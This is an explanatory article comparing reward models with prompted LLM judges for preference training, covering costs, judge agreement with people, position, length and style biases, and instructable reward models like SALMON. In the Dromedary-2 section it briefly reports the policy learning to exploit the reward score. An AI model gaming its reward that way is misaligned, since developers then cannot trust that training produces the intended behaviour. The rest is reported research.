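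Running a reward model also takes compute, but each score takes little because the model writes no text. As a rule of thumb, a language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. Suppose a reward model with 8 billion parameters scores two answers, reading 400 tokens each time, while a judge with 70 billion parameters reads an 830-token prompt twice, once with the answers in each order. The judge does about 18 times as much arithmetic, not counting any reasoning it writes.

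Many uses of a reward model multiply this difference. A developer may filter millions of stored answers, or have a model write 16 answers to a question and keep the best one. A reward model scores the 16 answers in 16 passes. A judge needs 240 calls if it compares every pair in both orders, but only 16 if it uses the ring described earlier or rates each answer separately.

Cost also affects which judge a developer can use. Lee and colleagues observe that even a very large model may be affordable when the judge only produces labels, because it isn't called during the policy's training. In direct judging, the same budget may only pay for a smaller model.

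Another practical advantage of a reward model is that the developer owns a copy that stays the same. Lee and colleagues warn that they can't guarantee exact reproducibility with the PaLM 2 models on Google Cloud because the hosted models may change. If a supplier updates a hosted judge, two runs with identical preference instructions could train towards different preferences. A developer can avoid this by running an open model as the judge.

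### How many labels is an instruction worth?

An instruction saves more when the developer has few labels. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, tested this with agents that play simple games. In one game, an agent called Alice bargains with a partner over books, hats and balls, and the user wants her to bargain in a particular style, such as stubborn or competitive. The researchers gave GPT-3 three example negotiations, each with a short explanation and a yes-or-no answer on whether Alice had shown that style. During training, GPT-3 answered the same question about Alice's new negotiations, and each answer became a reward of 1 or 0.

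Averaged over four styles, agents trained this way behaved as intended 80% of the time, compared with 33% for agents trained with a small learned reward and 84% for agents trained with the true definition of each style. But the learned reward was trained on only the same three examples, given as structured data without the explanations. With so few examples, the comparison mainly shows that GPT-3 had already learned something about what stubborn bargaining looks like.

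Kwon and colleagues also measured how many more labels the learned reward needed to match GPT-3's accuracy. In the bargaining game, it needed hundreds more to label negotiations as accurately. In a simpler game, where the agent accepts or rejects a proposed split of money, ten labelled examples were enough for the two to perform about equally well. With a single example, GPT-3 kept most of its accuracy if the example included an explanation, but lost about 32% on average without one.

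The experiments used small games and an early language model, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a chat assistant, but the pattern probably will. If a language model can already interpret the preference correctly, a few sentences describing it can replace many labels. This advantage shrinks as you collect more labels or as the preference becomes easier to learn from examples.

### AI labels, human labels and direct judging

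Lee and colleagues made the standard comparison for chat models, with far more data. They trained one reward model on AI labels and another on human labels, trained a policy against each, and had human evaluators compare the two policies' outputs.

| Task and measure | Starting model | Trained with human labels | Trained with AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate against the starting model | n/a | 73% | 71% |
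| Helpful dialogue: win rate against the starting model | n/a | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of harmless answers | 64% | 76% | 88% |

When evaluators compared the two trained policies with each other, the one trained on AI labels won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. Longer answers explain part of the gain over the starting model. After correcting for length, the win rates over that model on summaries fell to 61% with human labels and 59% with AI labels, so the two kinds of label remained about equally good.

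Adding AI labels to the human ones didn't help either. With a reward model trained on both, the summaries beat the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% with human labels alone in the same test, which isn't a significant difference.

Lee and colleagues then removed the reward model and used the judge's 1-to-10 ratings as the reward. They used PaLM 2-XS, the smallest judge, and compared the result with that of a reward model trained on the same judge's labels. Evaluators preferred the summaries from direct judging 60% of the time, or 56% after the length correction. The researchers suggest that direct judging won because it avoided the losses from training a reward model to imitate the judge, and because the judge couldn't go stale.

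Position bias is another possible reason. When PaLM 2-XS compared two summaries and their order was then swapped, it chose the same position both times in 56% of cases, so its choice often depended little on the summaries themselves. The larger PaLM 2-L did this in only 18% of cases. Position bias makes the small judge's comparisons poor training data for a reward model, but it can't affect a rating of a single summary. The test therefore compared two ways of prompting the judge as well as two ways of using its judgments. A larger judge, with less position bias, might have shown a smaller difference.

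Guo and colleagues compared a prompted judge with a reward model while keeping the training method the same. They used online DPO to train one policy on PaLM 2-L's verdicts and another on the scores of the reward model from their AI-labels pipeline. The policy trained with the reward model won less than 30% of the comparisons. But Gemini Pro was the only evaluator, and the scorers probably differed in size. Guo and colleagues say they followed Lee and colleagues' procedures, in which the reward models start from PaLM 2-XS. If so, the reward model was much smaller than the judge whose labels it was trained on.

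### The size of the judge

Guo and colleagues also varied the size of the direct judge while keeping the policy at PaLM 2-XS. The table shows how often each resulting policy's summaries beat those of four alternatives, as rated by Gemini Pro.

| Direct judge | Against the starting model | Against offline DPO on human labels | Against a reward model on AI labels | Against a reward model on human labels |
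|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82% | 36% | 41% | 50% |
| PaLM 2-S | 87% | 47% | 52% | 64% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95% | 82% | 82% | 87% |

Even the smallest judge improved the policy, but only the largest clearly beat all the alternatives. The reward model in the fourth column learned from PaLM 2-L's labels. On these figures, a developer who could only run PaLM 2-XS during training would have done better to have PaLM 2-L label a dataset once and train a reward model on those labels. In Lee and colleagues' study, however, the policy trained directly with PaLM 2-XS beat the starting model 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained with a reward model that learned from PaLM 2-L's labels. That study used human evaluators and ratings of single answers, so the two studies don't test quite the same thing, and the question remains open.

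A judge can be smaller than the policy it trains. Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S on judgments from the smaller PaLM 2-XS, and the trained model beat its starting model 77% of the time on the helpfulness task. It won 92% of the time when PaLM 2-L was the judge. Their explanation for the first result is that choosing the better of two answers is easier than writing one.

### How often judges agree with people

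On Guo and colleagues' three tasks, PaLM 2-L chose the same answer as the human rater 69% to 73% of the time, and Gemini Pro did about equally well. Guessing would give 50%. Lee and colleagues cite a figure of 73% to 77% for how often people agree with each other on the summaries, so a judge at 73% on that task agrees with the rater nearly as often as another person would.

Lee and colleagues report a higher figure, 78%, for PaLM 2-L on summaries. They counted only pairs on which the human rater was confident, which are easier, so the figure overstates how well the judge would do on all pairs. The small and extra-small versions scored 74% and 63%.

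Using more compute per verdict either raised agreement slightly or lowered it. Asking for a rationale raised agreement on summaries by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed prompt lowered agreement from 77% to 70%. Sampling 16 rationales in each order of the pair and averaging them, which takes 32 calls per pair, also lowered agreement, to between 73% and 76%.

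This last result illustrates how judges' errors differ from people's. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as low-noise and high-bias. If three raters each choose the better answer 75% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority vote will be right 84% of the time. Asking one judge three times helps less, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Collecting more labels reduces noise but reinforces bias, and a policy trained on biased labels will learn the bias.

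People also tend to prefer longer answers, so the term "low-bias" understates the bias in their labels. The difference between human and AI labels still matters when a developer decides how to spend a labelling budget. Liu and colleagues discuss work on combining many cheap but biased AI labels with a few good human ones, which can correct the errors that the AI labels share. A few hundred human labels cost little at $0.67 each, and a developer can use them to check whether a judge is wrong in a consistent direction.

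### Judges and reward models on recent benchmarks

GPT-3 and PaLM 2 are long out of date. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) offers a more recent comparison, using 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, a judge or reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth, Ties, uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well there, a judge or reward model has to rank every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one of the correct answers.

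A trained reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, leads their table with a score of 84.1, though it has only 8 billion parameters. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more expensive model used as a prompted judge, scored 79.5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5. Gemini did better on mathematics, with 89.8 against the reward model's 77.6, but the reward model was better at identifying safe answers and answers that strayed from the question.

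A year later, in *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) greatly improved prompted judges by changing only their prompts. For each domain, they had a language model study the judge's attempts at 100 labelled cases and write several procedures for evaluating answers. They kept the procedures that scored best on those cases, and the model then added more specific principles. The finished text, which they call a skill, goes into the judge's prompt for every later case in that domain. This method raised the average score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model, from 68.3 to 86.8.

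Yue and colleagues leave out the Ties domain, so this comparison uses the 2025 averages recalculated without it.

| Scorer | Type | Average over five domains | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a skill | Prompted judge | 86.8 | Yue and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 84.7 | Malik and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 79.5 | Malik and colleagues |
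| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 79.2 | Malik and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4 | Prompted judge | 75.0 | Malik and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B with a skill | Prompted judge | 70.5 | Yue and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Prompted judge | 68.3 | Yue and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted judge | 57.0 | Yue and colleagues |

The two-point lead at the top is too small to declare a winner. Yue and colleagues set aside 100 cases per domain to develop the skills, which left only about 60 in the domain for precise instructions. Because those 100 cases came from the benchmark, the skill may partly convey what this benchmark counts as a good answer. For instance, DeepSeek's safety score rose from 68 to 96, and a few sentences about when to refuse could account for much of that. The table also predates the newest commercial models, which might do better as judges.

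A reward model scores much higher than a prompted judge of the same size. Qwen3-8B scores 57.0 as a prompted judge and 70.5 with a skill, while a reward model built on it scores 79.5. Training therefore still helps a lot if the developer needs a small, cheap scorer and has labels for the preference. A large judge with a carefully developed prompt can match the quality of the best small reward model, but it costs more per answer.

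These benchmarks also test preferences that reward models were built for, such as accuracy and safety. Skywork's reward model doesn't take instructions, so whatever its score, a developer who later wants shorter answers can't prompt it to prefer them. Only a reward model that accepts instructions could adapt without retraining.

A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. Malik and colleagues report that a reward model works best when it comes from the same model family as the policy, and that a mismatch can noticeably worsen the result. In a small-scale comparison by Lee and colleagues, a reward model trained on labels from a basic prompt matched human preferences 77.9% of the time, compared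 with 74.2% for one trained on labels from a detailed prompt. Yet evaluators preferred the policy from the detailed prompt in 59% of comparisons. A developer choosing between a judge and a reward model would therefore learn more from a short training run with each than from their benchmark scores.

### Why not tell the finished model to be brief?

The cheapest option is to put "be brief" in the finished model's system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. The instruction takes effect immediately and can differ between users. Guo and colleagues' length experiment would have been more informative if it had included the starting model with such an instruction, because most developers would try that before paying for a training run.

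A system prompt adds to the cost of every request. At $1 per million tokens, a ten-token instruction adds $10,000 over a billion requests, and a 2,000-token style guide adds $2 million, unless the supplier discounts repeated text. For a single sentence about length, the extra tokens are rarely a good reason to train instead. Reliability is a better reason, since models often write more than they need to even when the prompt asks for concise answers.

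A developer can also move the system prompt into the model's weights, a technique called context distillation. The model first answers many questions with the instruction in its prompt. Training then teaches it to give the same answers without the instruction, by minimising

E[KL(π(·|c, x) ‖ π_θ(·|x))]

where c is the instruction, x is the user's question, π is the original model and π_θ is the one in training. This removes the cost of the extra tokens and needs no judge. But the new model copies the prompted model's failures along with its successes. If the prompted model still pads one answer in five, the distilled model will learn to do so too. A judge can compare two of the model's answers and reinforce the better one, so it can push the policy beyond what the instruction alone achieves. The two methods also work together: Sun and colleagues list context distillation among the ways to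 prepare a policy before reinforcement learning begins.

Training can also make the policy better at obeying such instructions. *Configurable Preference Tuning* (2025) trains policies to follow preference directives given at the time of use. In the running example, the developer would put a directive in the policy's prompt during training and give the judge the matching instruction. The short answer about the wine stain becomes y⁺ when the directive is "be brief", and the long one does when it is "explain your reasons". The DPO loss stays the same except that every probability depends on the directive c as well as the question x, so π(y|x) becomes π(y|c, x).

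After one such run, the developer or the user can switch between brief and detailed answers without further training. This removes the main remaining cost of direct judging. The run is more expensive, though, because the judge must compare answers under each directive. If 2,000 steps are enough for one preference, ten unrelated preferences might need up to ten times as many comparisons, or about $5,800 at the lower price with short rationales. The policy may also follow an unfamiliar directive less reliably than those it was trained on. A company that wants every answer to be short gains little from being able to switch, and a judge with one fixed instruction is simpler.

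## How faithfully do judges follow the instruction they are given?

The newest judges apply a clearly stated rule almost without error, but they also decide questions the instruction leaves open. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol pairs of answers in which each answer was better than the other on some criteria. When the prompt told it to name no winner in such cases, it named none in any of the 400 judgments. Without that rule, it named a winner in 176 of 400. Smaller and older judges have more basic faults. Some give the same verdict whatever the instruction, and some change their verdict when only the order of the answers changes.

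The judges' agreement with people, around 70% for PaLM 2-L, can't reveal these faults. A judge with a fixed preference for thorough answers will often agree with people, because people tend to like them too. But a developer who writes a preference into the prompt needs verdicts that change when the prompt changes. *PReMISE* (2026), which studies rubrics (preference instructions split into separate criteria), warns that "agreement is not validity", since several judges can agree on the same misreading.

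### The reversal test

A direct way to check whether a judge follows its instruction is to keep the two answers fixed, reverse the instruction, and count how often the verdict reverses. Suppose a developer has 100 pairs in which both answers are equally good but one is clearly shorter. The judge compares each pair twice, once with "prefer the shorter answer" in its prompt and once with "prefer the longer answer". The counts below are invented.

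| Verdict under "prefer the shorter answer" | Verdict under "prefer the longer answer" | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter | Longer | 62 |
| Longer | Longer | 30 |
| Shorter | Shorter | 6 |
| Longer | Shorter | 2 |

The judge reverses correctly on 62 pairs. On another 30 it picks the longer answer both times, so its length bias outweighs the instruction. It is right on 68 pairs under the first instruction and 92 under the second, an average accuracy of 80%. That average overstates how faithfully it follows the instruction, because a judge that ignored the instruction completely would never reverse but would still average 50%.

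Suppose people who receive no instruction about length prefer the longer answer in 70 of the 100 pairs. A judge that always picked the longer answer would agree with them 70% of the time, but it would be useless for training a model to be brief.

A judge that guessed would reverse correctly on about 25 pairs and in the wrong direction on another 25, so the two wrong reversals in the last row have to be counted too. Subtracting the wrong reversals from the right ones gives 60 for the judge in the table and about zero for guessing. The developer also has to choose pairs on which the verdict should reverse. For example, if the instruction makes length only a tie-break, an answer that leaves out a necessary step should lose whether the tie-break favours short answers or long ones.

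In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge changes its verdict when a yes-or-no criterion is reversed. They took 1,000 criteria from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians, and had a language model rewrite each one to mean the opposite. The judge, a small 2024 model, Qwen2.5-7B, then decided whether an answer met each version. Its verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for answers by one model and 32.2% for answers by another. The judge therefore usually gave the same verdict on a criterion and its opposite, whereas random verdicts would have differed in half the cases.

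Flaws in some of the rewritten criteria may partly explain this result. If "names the correct dose" became "names a wrong dose", an answer with no dose would fail both. The researchers checked the rewrites by hand, which should have caught many such cases. They also kept the criterion fixed and replaced an answer that met it with one that violated it. The verdict changed in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, which suggests this judge was weak at the whole task, not only at reading criteria.

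Stronger judges do far better on simple instructions. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulated users with opposite preferences, such as for verbose or concise answers. When the prompt contained only the preferences that mattered for a given pair of answers, the best models chose correctly more than 99% of the time. If a judge is that accurate under each of two opposite instructions, it must reverse its choice correctly on at least 98% of pairs. The pairs were easy by design, though, because the researchers kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 had made every choice correctly.

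A judge that scores one answer at a time needs a slightly different test. *APM* (2026), a benchmark of stylistic preferences, has the judge score how well an answer follows a principle and then how well it avoids the same principle. The two scores should add up to about 11 on the benchmark's scale. A judge that gives 8 for following "be brief" and 7 for avoiding it is probably rating the answer overall rather than its brevity. Of the models compared, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b offered the best balance of consistency and speed.

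### Priorities that the instruction leaves open

Following one criterion is easier than weighing several. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence of how judges weigh criteria. Its prompt asked for an overall preference and for separate preferences on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, without saying which of the five mattered most. Across a range of chat models, the correlation between the models' overall scores and their scores on a criterion, averaged over four judges, was 0.999 for style, 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness.

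In a follow-up test, GPT-4o mini judged altered versions of one model's answers. Changing an important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%, while compressing each answer as far as possible lowered it by 63%. A developer who adds "conciseness" to a list of criteria therefore can't assume that the judge will give it any weight. The prompt didn't say how to weight the criteria, though, so the judges' weighting didn't violate their instructions. The near-perfect correlation for style may be inflated, because the same prompt asked for both preferences and one could have influenced the other.

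Pan and colleagues tested judges with a prompt that does set a rule. An answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer is better on at least one criterion, the judge must report that the comparison is undecided and must not invent weights or count criteria to pick a winner. To rule out mistakes in reading the answers, the researchers replaced them with a list of which answer was better on each of five criteria.

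Six open-weight models, running without reasoning, handled every clear case correctly, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 undecided cases, depending on the model. In 577 instances, a model chose the same answer after the researchers swapped the order of the two. The chosen answer was always the one that was better on more criteria, which matches the majority vote that the prompt had banned.

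Judges almost stopped breaking the rule when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Three open-weight models with reasoning switched on broke it twice in 9,720 judgments. The longest reply grew from 17 tokens or fewer to between 293 and 1,511, depending on the set-up, so the developer has to pay for more judge tokens. Model size also matters when the judge has to read the answers themselves. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 84 of 400 judgments, Qwen3.8-27B in 31 and GPT-6.1-sol in none.

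But a judge can't recover a priority through reasoning if the developer never stated it. In 119 of the 176 cases where GPT-6.1-sol named a winner without the rule, its output gave no trade-off to justify the choice. Guo and colleagues' "helpful and very short" prompt also states no priority, so it doesn't settle a comparison between a more helpful answer and a shorter one.

Different judges fill such gaps in different ways. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For example, 19 judges compared two home-workout plans. All 19 found plan B more specific, and the 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight all found plan A more insightful, but the 19 judges split 11 to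 8 on which plan was better.

The researchers estimated each judge's priorities by fitting weights that predict its overall choices from its attribute verdicts. The weights were stable for any one judge but differed between judges. Google's Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while the older Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. A developer who replaces the judge with a newer model may therefore change the preference that the policy learns, even if the instruction stays the same. Different weights don't fully explain why judges disagreed, because judges that chose different winners agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time.

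Listing the important attributes in the prompt doesn't set their weights reliably. When Cao and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B a rubric of the six attributes that best predicted the reference labels, its accuracy rose, but its implied weights moved further from the target. Asking the judge about each attribute separately and combining the verdicts in code is more dependable. With weights learned from labels, this raised average agreement with the reference labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. The gain falls to 4.0 percentage points without one dataset that has unusually obvious differences in style.

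This remedy needs some of the labels that the instruction was supposed to replace, though not many. With 256 labels per dataset, four judges gained between 1.7 and 4.1 points. A developer who knows what trade-off they want could instead set the weights by hand and use no labels. Either way, judging six attributes in both answer orders takes 12 calls per pair instead of two.

### When one criterion affects the score on another

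Asking about several criteria in one prompt can also distort the verdict on each. In human raters, psychologists call this the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work on human ratings going back to 1920 as a reason to judge criteria separately. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a review of research on LLM judges, reports that they often confuse separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. A judge with this fault might rate a long answer as less helpful because the same prompt also asks about brevity.

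*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tests whether a judge's verdict on a criterion changes when the criterion appears in a list instead of alone. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways 88.7% of the time. Each answer had up to ten criteria, and all of its verdicts stayed the same for only 36% of answers. Random variation explains little of this, because repeated runs with the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time. Reordering the list could also change a verdict.

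Larger models were steadier on these yes-or-no criteria, with agreement rising from 81.9% for Qwen3-8B to 88.7% for the 32-billion-parameter version. But on a benchmark with scores from 0 to 4, agreement fell from 77.4% to 72.0%, so using a larger model doesn't reliably improve agreement.

The simplest remedy is to judge each criterion in a separate call. *RubricEval* (2026) found that this was more accurate than judging a whole checklist at once, and that explicit reasoning improved accuracy further, though GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 still struggled with its hard cases. If ten calls per answer cost too much, a developer can train the judge to give the same verdicts on a list as it gives on single criteria. In the interference study, this training raised Qwen3-8B's agreement on the 0-to-4 benchmark from 77.4% to 91.4%, but it did not help Qwen3-32B on HealthBench. It also brings back the work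 of training a model, which a written instruction was meant to avoid.

### Rewording and renumbering

A faithful judge should change its verdict when the meaning of the instruction changes, but not when only the wording does. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested the second requirement by reversing the scoring scale, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", while keeping every criterion the same. Subtracting the new score from 6 converts it back, so an answer that scored 4 on the usual scale should score 2 on the reversed one.

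Judges don't always repeat their scores when nothing changes, so the researchers ran the normal rubric twice and counted only the extra disagreement that the reversed scale caused. The table shows how often the scores matched exactly for five of the seven judges on a benchmark of news summaries.

| Judge | Same rubric twice | Normal and reversed scale | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
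| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 65% | 25 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98% | 81% | 17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 80% | 76% | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 78% | 3 |

Gemma and GPT-5.4 look almost equally good in the third column, but the reversal affected Gemma four times as much. GPT-5.4 was also less sensitive than GPT-4o mini on all five benchmarks, so OpenAI's newer model has less of this fault. Gemma-4-31B still has it despite also being recent, and the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 did worse than the 27-billion-parameter one on four of the five benchmarks.

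Kim and colleagues propose scoring each answer on both scales, converting the reversed score and averaging the two. This requires one extra call, and it made the result depend less on the direction of the scale without reducing agreement with human judgments. The method would suit a developer who uses a judge's 1-to-10 ratings directly as the reward.

Small edits that keep a prompt's meaning can also change a judge's verdicts substantially, according to several studies cited in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025). *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that judges' scores tend to vary less between versions of a prompt when the prompt describes the criterion in more detail. A judge's scores may therefore depend more on exact wording when the preference is only one line long.

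A developer can find out which verdicts are fragile by varying the wording and the answer order together. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses three versions of the criterion and two answer orders, so each judge gives six verdicts on every pair. Under one version, the judge must reject any answer with a material error. This changes the criterion's meaning somewhat, so a different verdict under that version isn't necessarily a fault.

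A judge's preferences can also depend on whether it rates answers or compares them. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had GPT-3.5 rate answers one at a time from 1 to 7 and also compare them in pairs. The ratings and comparisons disagreed on 59.4% of pairs, including pairs where the ratings tied but the comparison didn't. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but people's ratings and comparisons disagreed about as often (58%), so a better judge may not remove the difference. A developer who switches from comparisons to ratings should therefore expect the same preference to produce different training signals.

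### Position bias

Recent judges depend much less on the order of the answers than the first judges did. In *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle*, Bao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's Llama 2 chat models on questions about helpfulness and measured a bias towards the first answer of 82.3% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 37.3% in the 70-billion-parameter model. None of the five recent judges that Soumik tested on identical answers showed more than a slight bias.

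Judges can still show position bias on harder comparisons. Cao and colleagues excluded two of their 21 judges from part of their analysis because of severe position bias. In Pan and colleagues' test, GLM-4-9B chose the same label, A or B, after the answers were swapped in 766 of the 1,345 undecided cases. It didn't have this problem in the clear cases. Position therefore has the most influence when the instruction gives the judge little reason to prefer either answer, which is also when a brevity tie-break is supposed to decide.

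Swapping the order of the answers and keeping only the verdicts that stay the same removes many wrong verdicts. With the answers in their original order, the six models without reasoning picked 2,233 winners that the rule didn't allow. Only 577 of those choices stayed the same after the swap, so this check would have removed about three-quarters of the errors. The rest reflected a consistent preference for the majority, which swapping can't detect.

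Bao and colleagues had their judge reason before giving a verdict. It first answered the user's question, then criticised the two candidate answers using its own as a reference, and finally chose between them. This cut the 70-billion-parameter model's bias towards the first answer from 37.3% to 27.2%. Reward models trained on the resulting labels matched human choices 82.2% of the time, compared with 79.5% for those trained on labels from an ordinary prompt. The full method also included repeated votes in both orders and a measure of how strongly the judge preferred the winner, so the reasoning may explain only part of the improvement.

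In the same experiment, adding one worked example to the ordinary prompt lowered the judge's agreement with human choices from 79.5% to 78.2%. Lee and colleagues also saw agreement fall with eight examples. Both experiments tested general preferences that the judge already understood. In Kwon and colleagues' games, where the preference was less familiar, a single example worked well if it came with an explanation. Examples may therefore be most useful for showing what an unusual instruction means.

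### Judges that favour text like their own

Judges can recognise text they wrote and tend to prefer it. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises this research and adds that later work linked the preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, not only to which model family wrote it. In direct judging, both answers in a pair come from the policy, so the judge can't favour one for its author. But if familiarity is the cause, the judge could still prefer whichever answer reads more like its own writing, and training would move the policy towards the judge's style. This is an inference from the familiarity finding, and it would be worth testing before a long training run.

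The obvious remedy is to use several judges from different model families, which should find different text familiar. The same paper cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different families tracked human raters better than one large judge did. It also cites a case in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of human raters, so consistent scores aren't necessarily good ones. A panel also can't correct a bias that all its members share. Style dominated the overall verdict for all four judges that Feuer and colleagues tested, so averaging their verdicts would not have removed that preference.

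### Judging on behalf of a described person

A preference instruction can describe a person instead of a quality and ask the judge to choose what that person would like. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, tested this by giving the judge details about real people, such as demographics and interests, and asking it to pick the answer each person had preferred. GPT-4 was right 72.5% of the time on average across four datasets, where guessing would score 50%. It scored 94.6% on a dataset where one answer plainly matched the description, but only 63.5% on survey opinions and 59.1% on reactions to news stories.

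Much of this failure comes from what the profiles leave out. On 300 survey questions, human annotators who read the same profiles did about as well as GPT-4 (63.3% compared with 62.3%). The judge can't follow a preference that the profile doesn't contain, and it can't infer much about what someone likes to drink from the fact that they are a doctor.

Asking for a certainty rating helps identify such cases. When GPT-4 rated its certainty at 80 or more out of 100, it was right on 90% of pairs from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and on 80% of the survey questions. However, only 120 of 991 PRISM pairs met that threshold, so a developer who trained only on confident verdicts would need about eight times as many pairs. The method also depends on the judge, since GPT-3.5's confident verdicts were little or no more accurate than its others.

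The more recent test by Ghate and colleagues has the opposite problem, because the profile includes the information the judge needs but also much that is irrelevant. It lists about 200 statements of a user's values and four of their style preferences, and usually only a few matter for the pair being compared. Accuracy fell from over 99% with only the relevant preferences to at most 75% with the full profile. The judges and reward models tested, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, could follow each preference but often failed to identify the relevant ones.

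The judges also favoured style over values, by a margin of 33 percentage points, when one answer matched the user's preferred style, the other matched the user's values, and the prompt didn't say which came first. Stating the priority improved accuracy. Reasoning before the verdict added 5 to 6 points for GPT-4.1 mini when the prompt described the user's values, but made no difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ran with its thinking mode off and a short limit on its output. By far the largest improvement came from cutting the user's profile down to the preferences that matter for the two answers being compared. A developer who wants short answers for one type of user would do better to write "this user prefers short answers" than to give the judge the user's full profile.

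## Can a reward model be trained once to follow any instruction?

A reward model can learn to follow many written instructions, but the tests so far give only weak evidence that it can follow any instruction. An instructable reward model scores an answer based on the prompt and a written instruction that states the preference. The developer trains it once, and each new preference then requires only a new instruction and another training run for the policy.

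Developers train this kind of reward model specifically to score answers, hoping a small one can replace a large, expensive LLM judge.

Ordinary preference labels can't teach a reward model to use an instruction. With an instruction p added, the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

−log σ(r(p, x, y⁺) − r(p, x, y⁻))

If the same answer wins regardless of p, the model can reach a low loss while ignoring p. So the training data must include pairs whose label depends on the instruction, like the two wine-stain answers under opposite instructions. The main problem in building an instructable reward model is getting enough of these labels.

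### SALMON's training labels

In SALMON, Sun and colleagues got the labels from the model they were about to train. They took 9,800 opening prompts from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, and sampled two answers to each. The same model then judged every pair under ten principles, including "Concise", "Ethical" and "Creative". Its preference under each principle is the log-probability of choosing answer A minus that of choosing answer B, averaged over both orders of the answers.

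Each training example for the reward model combines several principles. The researchers draw a few at random and replace some of them with negative versions. The label then follows the principle under which the two answers differ most, as in their own example:

| Principle drawn | Score of answer A | Score of answer B | Which answer it favours | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2 | 1 | A | 1 |
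| Ethical, negated | 3 | 5 | A, because lower is now better | 2 |
| Specific | 6 | 5 | A | 1 |

The negated principle has the largest gap, so A gets the label. With the ordinary version of "Ethical", B would win by two points and get the label, even though A is better on the other two principles. The negative version, which tells the AI to "avoid producing content that is free from" offensive material, is almost identical to the ordinary one. A reward model has to detect this small difference in wording to get both labels right.

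The largest-gap rule also gives some principles priority over others. In the instruction, the principles are unranked, and a good answer should meet all of them. But if two answers differ slightly in length and greatly in creativity, creativity decides the label. Adding "Concise" to such a list may therefore change little, as with prompted judges.

The negative version of "Concise" is a poor opposite because it calls for an answer that avoids addressing the task. Training on it teaches the reward model about evasiveness rather than length, so it does little to help the model follow "prefer the longer answer".

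### Dromedary-2

Sun and colleagues used the reward model to train Dromedary-2, a chat assistant built on Meta's LLaMA-2-70b. For each prompt in this stage, the reward model received three principles drawn at random from a set of 14. The researchers also added corrective principles when the policy learned to exploit the score.

On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 marks out of 10, Dromedary-2 scored 7.4 and LLaMA-2-Chat scored 6.9. Sun and colleagues list no human preference annotations for Dromedary-2 and over 1.4 million for LLaMA-2-Chat. However, LLaMA-2-Chat did better on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, winning 92.7% of the comparisons to Dromedary-2's 88.3%.

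Training against the instructable reward model accounts for only part of the MT-Bench score. Dromedary-2 already scored 6.91 before that stage, about the same as LLaMA-2-Chat. The figure of zero human labels counts only new labels collected for the researchers' own model. The reward model's preliminary training used 160,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset.

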